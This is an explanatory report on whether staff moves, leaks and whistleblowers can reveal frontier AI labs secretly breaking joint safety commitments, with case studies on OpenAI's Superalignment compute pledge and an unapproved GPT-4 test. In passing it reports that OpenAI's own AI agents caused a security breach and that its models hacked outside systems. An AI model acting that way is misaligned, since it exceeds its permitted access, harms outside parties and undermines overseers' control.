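# Staff moves, leaks and whistleblowers as a check on AI labs' safety commitments

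## What a secret breach is and how rivals might learn of it

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that develop the most capable AI models. In 2026 the leaders of several frontier labs began to speak publicly about slowing down together for safety. As in arms control, each party to such an arrangement needs to know whether the others are keeping their word. Suppose two labs agree to wait three months before starting their next big training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model. One lab waits, but the other starts in the second week under a dull project name while its executives keep assuring the rival that nothing has begun.

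Labs have already delayed training for their own reasons. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that a security breach by the company's own AI agents had forced it to pause model training. At the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that his company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates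 a far smaller effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The group's model suggests that such a delay, if research continues meanwhile, holds back dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. If that is roughly right, a lab would gain little by breaking only a promise about when to start training, and would have more to gain by breaking limits on the research itself.

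Axios describes the labs' position as a prisoner's dilemma. Each lab does better by pressing on whatever its rival does, because it takes the lead if the rival waits and avoids falling behind if the rival does not. Both therefore press on, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. An agreement can change this calculation if cheating brings a quick response. A lab that learns of a breach within days can start its own run and be only days behind the cheat, rather than the three months behind it would be if it took that long to find out. Whether an agreement deters cheating therefore depends heavily on the detection lag, the time between the start of a breach and when other parties learn of it.

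### Changes of policy, broken promises and secret breaches

A safety commitment is a public or mutual promise by a lab to do, limit or refrain from something for the sake of safety. Some departures from a commitment are open changes of policy, which nobody needs to detect. For instance, Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in research on the capabilities of later ones. Amodei presents the waiting period as an experiment. If Anthropic announced next spring that the experiment was over, critics might object, but they wouldn't need an informant to find out.

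A lab breaks a promise when it fails to deliver what it said it would, whether or not it explains why. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, that some of the leading developers have put less into safety than they had promised. In a secret breach, or secret defection, the lab also lets others believe that it is keeping its commitment, as in the example of the run with the dull name. The line between a broken promise and a secret breach is not sharp. A lab that misses a spending target and keeps quiet about it has arguably committed a secret breach once other labs are holding back because they rely on the promise.

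### Inspectors, and the people who talk anyway

Formal verification here means checking compliance through agreed rights of access, inspection, measurement or audit. (Computer scientists use the phrase for mathematical proofs about software.) Informal verification means learning about compliance from staff moves, leaks and whistleblowers, without any agreed right to the information.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, draw a similar distinction for treaties between states. Some of their ten methods, including whistleblowers and satellite images, don't need the suspected party's consent, but inspections do. Inspecting an AI developer could involve interviews, audits of documents and training transcripts, and possibly a code review. Wasil and colleagues assume that the suspected party is actively trying to hide what it does, so a channel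 that fails against concealment would be of little use.

Informal verification depends on insiders, meaning current or former employees and contractors who know facts the lab has not published. Their knowledge can reach others through three channels, which differ in who learns of it first.

When an insider joins a rival, the rival hears first, through the insider's new colleagues or even a recruiter. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the frontier as "a single, tightly connected ecosystem" in which a small pool of researchers circulates. Google, for example, lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic within a month. Information can also pass before anyone changes jobs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that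 those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. Apple alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that the company used internal Apple codenames to extract confidential information from prospective hires.

A leak is an unauthorised disclosure of internal information, usually to the press. The reporter hears first, and everyone else, including the rival and the accused lab, hears when the story is published. Press reports can come late. On 29 September 2026 the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings. They had done so months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

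Whistleblowing is an insider's report of wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation, such as a manager, a board member or a regulator. Rivals do not normally receive these reports, and a regulator may investigate for months without telling them. The channel best placed to stop a breach may therefore do little to reassure a rival lab that is still waiting.

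### Six links

For a rival to learn of a secret breach in time, without inspectors, six things have to happen.

1. An insider sees the fact. Someone has to come across the training run or the skipped test. A lab can make this less likely by compartmentalisation, which means limiting each employee's access to the projects he or she works on. Wasil and colleagues name secrecy measures and small organisations as ways to defeat whistleblowing.

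2. The insider recognises it as a breach. An engineer may notice that thousands of chips are busy and have no idea that the company promised to leave them idle. Vague terms make this worse, and so does an agreement whose details only executives know.

3. The insider tells someone. A confidentiality agreement, a contract that forbids disclosing an employer's non-public information, stands in the way. So may a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the employer even where no secret comes out. The lab may also claim the information as a trade secret, commercially valuable knowledge that the law protects because its owner keeps it secret. And some insiders will simply approve of the breach.

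4. The news reaches the rival. A complaint to the board can stop at the board, and a reporter with a single source may decide not to publish.

5. The rival believes it. The accused lab will probably deny the story, and some stories will be false alarms, reports or rumours of a breach that did not happen. A lab that abandons a joint limit because of a false alarm has wrecked the agreement for nothing.

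6. The news arrives in time to respond. Wasil and colleagues want warning signs to be "early and reliable", and by early they mean before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage. How early that is depends on the promise. News of a breached three-month delay could take several weeks and still be useful, whereas a breach of a 14-day waiting period is over in a fortnight.

A rival learns of a breach only if every link in the chain holds, so one weak link can keep the breach secret. If each link held nine times in ten, independently of the rest, the whole chain would hold only about half the time. But when a breach has two hundred witnesses, the chain has many chances to start. Silence is weak evidence that a lab is keeping its commitments if breaches usually come out, and almost no evidence if they seldom do.

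The AI cases from 2023 to 2026, and the earlier Soviet biological weapons programme, can be judged by these links. The questions for each case are who knew, how the fact got out, how long that took, how accurate the account was and whether a rival could have acted on it.

### Why the matter is live in late 2026

Until 2026 labs had little reason to ask whether a rival was secretly breaking a joint limit, because joint limits were hardly under discussion. On 4 June Anthropic published "When AI builds itself", a report calling for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause in AI development. Axios reported that no other frontier lab had openly done this before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats the report as more important than the company's dispute with the US government that month. According to a summary from Fudan University,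 Anthropic argued that a lab pausing alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims, and that labs in several countries should stop together, provided the pause could be effectively verified.

On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The software developer Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that the letter is a request to prepare for coordination, not a call to slow down now. Fortune's (2026) report on the letter emphasised the need to verify that a slowdown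 is happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

The proposals became more specific in the autumn. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Pachocki as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established". The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on all frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the four layers of control the companies agreed to: internal controls on models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an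 independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Tom Wheeler (2026) objects that it leaves the companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Amodei's essay of 30 November goes further and outlines legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a lab could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei still opposes a general pause. Of everything proposed in 2026, the waiting period may be the hardest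 to check from outside, because only people inside a lab can see what a new model is doing in the research department during its first two months, whereas anyone can see whether a company has published a risk assessment.

### Those who rely on insiders and those who want inspectors

In a 2024 open letter, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote that as long as governments have no effective oversight of the companies, staff are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". The Hill also quotes their complaint that broad confidentiality agreements stop them from voicing concerns to anyone but the companies. The letter is therefore mixed evidence for informal verification, because the signatories vouch for insiders' knowledge but also report that contracts stop them from sharing it with outsiders.

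Baker and colleagues come closest to making a technical argument on the same side. Their working paper describes six layers of verification for agreements between states, three of which depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel and national intelligence work. These three could be the most readily available, since they need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues argue that any one of the six, fully built, could verify compliance on its own. Yet they rate the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. States would also set up these programmes deliberately, with protected channels for reporting, whereas the labs' informal channels are whatever happens to exist. Labs may be easier to watch than states in one respect, since a company cannot stop an employee from leaving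 to work for a competitor. Neither the letter's signatories nor the RAND team claims that labs cannot keep secrets.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), by contrast, Amodei calls for outside evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access to every frontier lab, which he calls the "key step" for making any pacing commitment verifiable. He cites the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to the arrangement without waiting for its rivals. Lifland thinks Amodei's programme is much too weak and would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, but supports the embedded evaluators.

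Much of the disagreement is about how many people a breach requires. A forbidden training run on thousands of chips involves many people, any of whom might talk. Letting a finished model start on research a few weeks early might take a handful of people who all wanted to do it.

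## Researchers who move between rival labs

Someone who has seen a lab secretly break a safety commitment is most useful to a rival lab if they go to work there. How likely that is depends on how often people leave each lab and where they go next.

### How many people move

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) compared staff retention at the big AI companies. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, 80% of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic lost about 11% of these hires each year and OpenAI about 18%. Both rates are higher than the roughly 9% attrition that SignalFire (2026) found among engineers at twelve large technology companies, though lower than headlines about defections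 might suggest.

Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports newer figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people in these jobs for each one it lost, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta three. DeepMind's ratio fell from about twelve in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left DeepMind in the latest twelve months, 60% went to three rivals, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki relied on public information and may have missed people. It also left out managers and executives, who are most likely to know exactly what a lab has promised.

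Typical tenure is short, mainly because the labs are growing so fast. By Zeki's count, the number of researchers and engineers has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. At that pace, at least 60% of Anthropic's technical staff and about half of OpenAI's arrived within the past year. Those who came from a rival lab still have fairly fresh memories of working there.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how long a rival would wait to hire someone who knows of a breach. If 200 people at DeepMind knew of one and left at about 12% a year, the rate SignalFire's figures imply, about two would leave each month. If a quarter of them joined Anthropic, it would gain a witness about every two months, which is as long as the shortest waiting period in Amodei's proposed legislation. If only 20 people knew, the average wait would be about 20 months. The estimate mixes figures from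 different years. It also assumes that knowing about a breach doesn't make people more likely to leave, which may be wrong.

### The moves of 2026

In January 2026, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left Thinking Machines Lab, the startup they co-founded with OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and returned to OpenAI. Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team, also returned (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*). Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had left for Meta in late 2025. Lilian Weng stepped down in the summer of 2026, the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Axios cites a report that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI.

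OpenAI's head of applications, Fidji Simo, said that the January hires had been in the works for several weeks. OpenAI was therefore talking to people while they still worked for a competitor, and could in principle have learned something from them before they moved. Many more people interview than move, and the labs have plenty of staff to interview them. SignalFire's 2026 report puts human resources and recruiting at 9.2% of the workforce at frontier labs, a higher share than at the big technology companies. Thinking Machines and OpenAI also disagree about the circumstances in which Zoph left. If someone who had moved reported a breach, the accused lab could use a dispute like this to describe the witness as someone with a grudge.

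Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI and John Jumper left it for Anthropic within a day of each other in June. Shazeer had co-led Google's work on the Gemini models, and Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures. Nolan adds that two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed Jumper, and that 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors have now left DeepMind. When colleagues move together, the new employer can compare their accounts, which would make a report of a breach easier to believe.

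Some of these people would make better witnesses than others. A co-lead of Gemini would probably know when Google planned to start its next big training run, while a specialist in protein structure might not. Weng came from a startup, so OpenAI can't have learned much from her about its main rivals. But if she leaves OpenAI again, she may know a lot about whether it observes limits on self-improving AI. Some researchers don't take their knowledge to a rival lab, such as Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, who left in August with three senior colleagues to start their own company, Discovery Loop.

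The press accounts attribute the moves to money, computing power and the freedom to choose one's research. None of them mentions researchers giving their new labs information about safety commitments. This is weak evidence that it didn't happen, since a lab that received such information would be unlikely to announce it. In the first half of 2026, there was also no joint limit between labs for researchers to report on.

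### What a mover can carry

An engineer who has spent three years training large models at one lab and then joins another is free to take her general skill with her, such as a knack for finding out why a training run has stalled. The new employer may ask about this skill freely, and it stays useful for years. The law professor Orly Lobel says in Daily Journal's *Apple-OpenAI dispute puts hiring practices under trade secrets microscope* (2026) that employees who could not talk up their experience and performance would get no outside offers. But the new employer cannot learn from the engineer's general skill whether her old lab keeps its promises.

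The engineer also knows methods, such as which mixtures of training data worked and which promising ideas failed. The law is harder to apply to these. Elizabeth Rowe, another law professor, told the Daily Journal that expertise and proprietary information are sometimes very hard to tell apart, especially in senior people who helped develop the information. An interviewer can safely ask what sort of problems the engineer worked on, but can't safely ask for an unpublished training recipe. DeepMind's publication rules give some idea of how long methods stay valuable. It holds back some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months, according to a Financial Times report that Nolan cites.

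Researchers who move also know their old lab's plans, such as when the next training run starts, how many chips it will use and when the product comes out. Labs have commercial reasons for keeping these plans secret, so a rival that asks about them takes a serious risk. The information goes stale within months because managers change the plans and the launch makes them public.

Finally, the engineer may know whether her old lab keeps its rules. She may have seen staff skip a promised safety test, or use a new model in the research department during a waiting period. A pacing agreement depends on this knowledge, but it is difficult to separate from the lab's plans, since anyone who says that a forbidden run began in the second week also discloses the date of the run. Her first-hand knowledge ends on her last day, and the old lab can begin a breach the following week without her noticing. If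 she did see a breach, her report is too late for a quick response once the limit has expired, but a rival can still use it when deciding whether to trust that lab again.

Old colleagues may keep a researcher up to date for a while after she moves to a rival lab. OpenAI's *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026) reproduces messages in which Apple employees were still asking a former colleague about their projects six weeks after he had left. One participant called the conversation "highly irregular" and asked to leave it.

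### The suits against OpenAI

Trade-secret law limits what a lab can do with the knowledge researchers bring from a rival. *Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans*, an article by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, sets out the federal test. A company must show that it had a trade secret and took reasonable measures to protect it, that the defendant misappropriated it, and that this caused or threatened harm. Acquiring the secret by improper means is enough for liability, even if the defendant never uses it.

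Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, brought the first of these suits. In August 2025 it sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok chatbot to take with him to OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had poached employees and encouraged them to steal confidential information. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026 because xAI had identified eight people who left for OpenAI at around the same time, but no misconduct by OpenAI itself.

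xAI amended its complaint, and in June Lin dismissed the case for good. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her reasoning. Questions about past projects are a routine part of hiring, she held, and a contrary ruling could expose employers to liability "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Elon Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*.

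Li was in a harder position than OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* includes comments the lawyer Sarah Tishler made in February about his dilemma. If he stayed silent, xAI could use that against him in the civil suit, and if he answered, prosecutors could use his answers in a criminal case. Anyone thinking of taking documents to a rival as proof of a breach would have to consider similar risks.

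Apple's suit against OpenAI is about consumer hardware, but it deals directly with the questioning of job candidates. In its *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), filed in July, Apple accuses OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary and two former Apple employees, Tang Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, and the engineer Chang Liu. Apple alleges that Tan used its internal codenames to ask candidates about unannounced products and told them to bring "actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell". OpenAI also allegedly demanded slide presentations too detailed to give without revealing secrets. Apple further alleges that Liu downloaded dozens of confidential files from its network after joining OpenAI. Much of Apple's evidence consists of messages left on its own laptops. In August Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees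 had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

OpenAI denies wanting or having any of Apple's trade secrets. It says that Tan has always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information, that Apple employees had asked Liu for help finding files, and that Apple often fails to cut off departing employees' access. It also says Apple never raised the specific allegations before suing. Reuters' *OpenAI Seeks Dismissal of Apple's Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued Apple had neither demonstrated a protectable secret nor plausibly alleged that any defendant misappropriated one.

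At a hearing on 14 October, Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction, though he called one of its requests, a forensic inspection of every device holding Apple secrets, a "huge ask". Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's complaint that Apple was treating "ordinary job interviews" as theft. Two days after the hearing, the judge instead approved an agreement between the parties. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) summarises its terms. The defendants may not access, use or disclose Apple's confidential information, and they had 14 days to submit copies of the devices and accounts that hold it for inspection by Apple's expert. The agreement made the injunction request moot and left the claims undecided.

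Later in October the court ordered OpenAI to give Apple more details of its recruitment practices, as AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reports. The trial will not begin before July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026).

For rival labs, the most interesting allegation in the case may be one OpenAI made against Apple. Hours before the October hearing, OpenAI told the court that an employee who had joined it from Apple and later returned there had sent more than a hundred highly confidential files to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's product plans to senior Apple executives. Apple says it found no evidence of this. If OpenAI is right, a single returning employee gave a company's plans to its competitor's senior executives, which is the kind of disclosure a rival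 lab would need to learn of a breach of safety commitments. But OpenAI also learned of the alleged disclosure, and asked for time to investigate and perhaps sue.

### The risk in asking about compliance

Judge Lin's ruling protects a lab that asks recruits what they have worked on, but a debriefing about a rival's compliance goes much further. For example, the interviewer might ask our engineer whether her last lab started a training run during an agreed pause. Rowe says the inquiry covers both whether the candidate understands that she owes her old employer confidentiality and whether the interviewer knows that an answer would breach that duty. Both would be hard to deny in a compliance debriefing, since the question is meant to reveal what the other lab has hidden.

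In a debriefing about a broken promise, a useful answer would probably include dates, numbers of chips or details of a model, all of which have commercial value. The new employer could argue that the broken promise itself is not a trade secret, and that argument may well have some merit. But Lobel draws the legal line at questions "calculated to elicit proprietary information rather than transferable expertise", and a debriefing of this kind seems to cross it.

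To sue over the debriefing, the old lab would have to identify the secret, which might confirm the breach. It could avoid this by asking the court to seal the papers, or by suing over something else the engineer let slip in the same conversation.

Lawyers recommend roughly the opposite of debriefing recruits. Lowenstein Sandler advises that recruits from competitors should confirm that they will not use or disclose a former employer's confidential information. A lab that follows this advice loses one of its best sources of information about its rivals. Two labs could preserve that source by agreeing that departing staff may tell the other side about breaches, though that right would already be a small piece of formal verification. A recruit could still mention a breach over lunch, but a lab's leaders would find it awkward to abandon a joint limit because of a remark their lawyers would not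 have wanted them to hear.

### Non-competes in California and Britain

A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since the nineteenth century. Its courts also reject the argument that people will inevitably use old secrets in a new job, so an employer cannot block a move on that ground alone. Mark Lemley of Stanford told the Daily Journal that it is legal in California to hire many of a competitor's staff and to coach them on how to leave. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, and a researcher can leave one and start at the other within days.

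DeepMind is based in London, where courts will enforce a non-compete that goes no further than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) mentions reports that DeepMind holds some AI researchers to non-competes of six to twelve months, during which they receive their normal salaries and do no work. A long paid notice period has much the same effect if the employer keeps the employee away from current projects.

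Such a gap removes most of a witness's value for a quick response. If a researcher saw a forbidden project start on her last day at DeepMind and then sat out a six-month clause, she would join a rival three months after a 90-day waiting period had ended. With a twelve-month clause, she would be nine months late. She could talk to friends at the rival in the meantime, but DeepMind would still be paying her. British staff are therefore likely to pass on information more slowly than Californian staff, and a company with offices in both places might consider that when deciding where to put a project it wanted to hide.

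### Why labs cannot agree to stop hiring from each other

US antitrust law forbids labs from agreeing not to hire each other's staff, though such an agreement could appeal to labs that worry about what departing employees might tell a competitor. Employers compete for workers much as they compete for customers, and companies that make these agreements hold down pay, just as a cartel of buyers holds down prices.

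In September 2010 the US Department of Justice sued six Silicon Valley companies, Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar, over agreements that pairs of them had made in the 2000s not to cold-call each other's employees. The department treated the agreements as unlawful even without proof of harm, because they weren't necessary for any legitimate joint project. The companies settled and promised to stop. About 64,000 technical workers then sought damages in a class action. Judge Lucy Koh rejected a first settlement of $324.5 million as too low, and in 2015 she approved one of $415 million from Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe. Since 2016 the department has said that it may prosecute such agreements as crimes.

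The law allows some restraints that a genuine collaboration needs, and labs might claim that an agreement not to hire each other's staff was part of a joint safety project. But they would have trouble explaining why safety required barring anyone who had seen a breach from working for the lab it harmed. As long as the law stands, then, frontier labs cannot lawfully agree to close this channel, however much each would like to protect its secrets.

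### Who leaves, and in which direction

A single lab can still do a lot to keep staff who know about a breach from leaving. Nolan's 2025 article repeats a Reuters report that OpenAI offered staff retention bonuses of more than $2 million and extra equity worth $20 million or more to stop them from joining the startup of its co-founder Ilya Sutskever. On those terms, keeping twenty people who knew about a breach would cost about $440 million, which a company aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion could perhaps afford.

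Even without such payments, the people who leave differ from those who stay. The loyal staff a lab would choose to carry out a breach are probably the least likely to join a competitor. Those who leave for more money may not have noticed anything wrong, or may not care much. A few leave over safety, as Jan Leike did in 2024 when he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic with a public complaint about "shiny products". They are more willing to talk, but they may also be quicker to believe the worst, so a rival that relied on them would hear about more breaches and get more false alarms.

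A more serious difficulty is that staff move mostly in one direction, toward Anthropic. SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. SignalFire's researchers thought some of this was to be expected because Anthropic was the fashionable new startup and DeepMind was a larger, older team. Zeki's figures for 2026 suggest that the imbalance has lasted, since Anthropic is now the leading destination for people leaving DeepMind.

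Under an agreement among the three labs, Anthropic would therefore regularly hire people who had recently worked at the other two, while they would hire few recent Anthropic employees. News can also travel through Meta or a startup, but each extra step adds delay and hearsay. These flows may change. Axios reports that some researchers have been seeking equity in Anthropic or OpenAI ahead of a stock market listing. Once they can sell their shares, they will have less reason to stay. Until the flows change, Anthropic could hide a breach from its rivals more easily than they could hide one from it. It would also find it harder to convince them that it was keeping its word, so it has its own reason to want inspectors.

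## Promises at OpenAI that insiders said were not kept, 2023 to 2024

Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, had led a team to which OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of its computing power. People who knew the team's work told reporters that it never got close to that much. Within weeks, two more accounts came out, one that Microsoft had tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users in India before a joint safety board reviewed it, and another that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests of a later model, GPT-4o, into one week.

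### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team. Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, were to find out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), contains two versions of OpenAI's pledge of computing power, or compute. At the top, OpenAI says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it spreads the same 20% over four years and assigns it to the general problem of aligning superintelligent AI, a task to which it expected many teams to contribute.

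OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that July, but people almost at once began leaving out the date. A South China Morning Post headline referred to a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, and Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The team was short of chips even as it appeared to be doing well from outside, publishing experiments in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything near 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller share through the ordinary budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. When the team asked for extra capacity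 between reviews, managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

At least 25 people, along with the executives who set the budget, were in a position to notice the compute shortfall, but for more than ten months none of them told the public. On 17 May 2024 Leike, who had just resigned, wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Bloomberg reported the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team (Goldman, 2024). One member then told TechCrunch that the company had often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute, in an article that Nex AI News reposted on 18 May as *OpenAI created a team to control ‘superintelligent’ AI* (2024). On 21 May, four days after a senior person had first spoken under his own name, Kahn reported,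 citing six sources, that OpenAI had broken its promise.

Five of Kahn's six sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then reinstated him. Sutskever had voted for the firing and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its budget. The sixth source said the problem had existed from the start. The detection lag was therefore between six and ten months, depending on which account is right and when the shortfall became a breach.

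OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike publicly and described a plan that put more weight on testing models already in development. On 22 July five US senators asked Altman in a letter whether OpenAI would honour its commitment to spend "20 percent of its computing resources" on safety research, wording that again differed slightly from the company's promise. Altman posted on 1 August that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company" (Engadget, *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*). OpenAI told the senators that it had always meant the commitment that way and was still upholding it.

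The second version of the pledge, with its many teams, partly supports this reading. The rest of the announcement fits it less well, because there OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. No regulator or court has ruled on the matter, and OpenAI faced no penalty beyond bad press and the loss of staff.

### What 20% could mean

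One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

The real number of chips is secret, so this example assumes that OpenAI had secured 100,000 by July 2023 and could use all of them for the next four years. A chip-year is one chip running for a year. The last row of the table shows the newspapers' interpretation of the promise, a fifth of all the chips OpenAI owns, assuming that its stock doubles every year.

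| Reading of the pledge | Chips due in year 1 | Chips due in year 4 | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the secured chips in every year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 chip-years |
| 5% in every year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 chip-years |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 chip-years |
| 20% of a stock that doubles yearly | 20,000 | 160,000 | 300,000 chip-years |

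The most generous reading of the promise requires fifteen times as much as the least generous. In the first year, when the insiders were watching, the amounts due differ by a factor of twenty.

If a researcher on the team had learned in May 2024 that it had exactly 1,500 chips, they still couldn't have said whether the company had broken its promise. If the promise was 20% a year, the company would have delivered less than a tenth of what it owed. If it was 5% a year, the company would have delivered 30%. If the company meant to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, the team would have been ahead of schedule.

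On the back-loaded reading, OpenAI has not yet broken its promise, because the four years from the announcement end on 5 July 2027. If OpenAI had a million such chips by that summer, it could provide all 20,000 chip-years in about a week, so a critic could hardly show a breach before the last days of June.

The researcher also has trouble determining the total. Members of the team knew how much compute they had received, but to calculate the percentage they needed to know how much OpenAI had "secured", which might include chips it had ordered but not yet installed. Only a few executives and finance staff would have had that number. If the 20% covers safety work across the whole company, someone must also add up the compute every other team used for safety and decide whether to count things like a filter that blocks abusive requests to ChatGPT.

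Vague wording therefore weakens informal verification, because it makes it harder for insiders to recognise a breach and for rivals to believe their reports. It protects a lab that is cheating, since the lab can choose the loosest reading after the story breaks. It also exposes an honest lab to false alarms, because an employee who expected 20,000 chips and sees 5,000 may sincerely report a breach. If OpenAI had promised the Superalignment team 20,000 chips from 1 October 2023, all 25 members could have known on 2 October whether it had kept its promise.

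### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor at the time, had a joint deployment safety board. Kevin Roose of the New York Times wrote in June 2024 that the board was "supposed to review new models for major risks before they were publicly released". This is Roose's paraphrase of the arrangement, and it does not specify whether a trial on a limited number of users counts as a public release.

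Roose's source was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI until that April and helped organise the 2024 open letter on the right to warn the public. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

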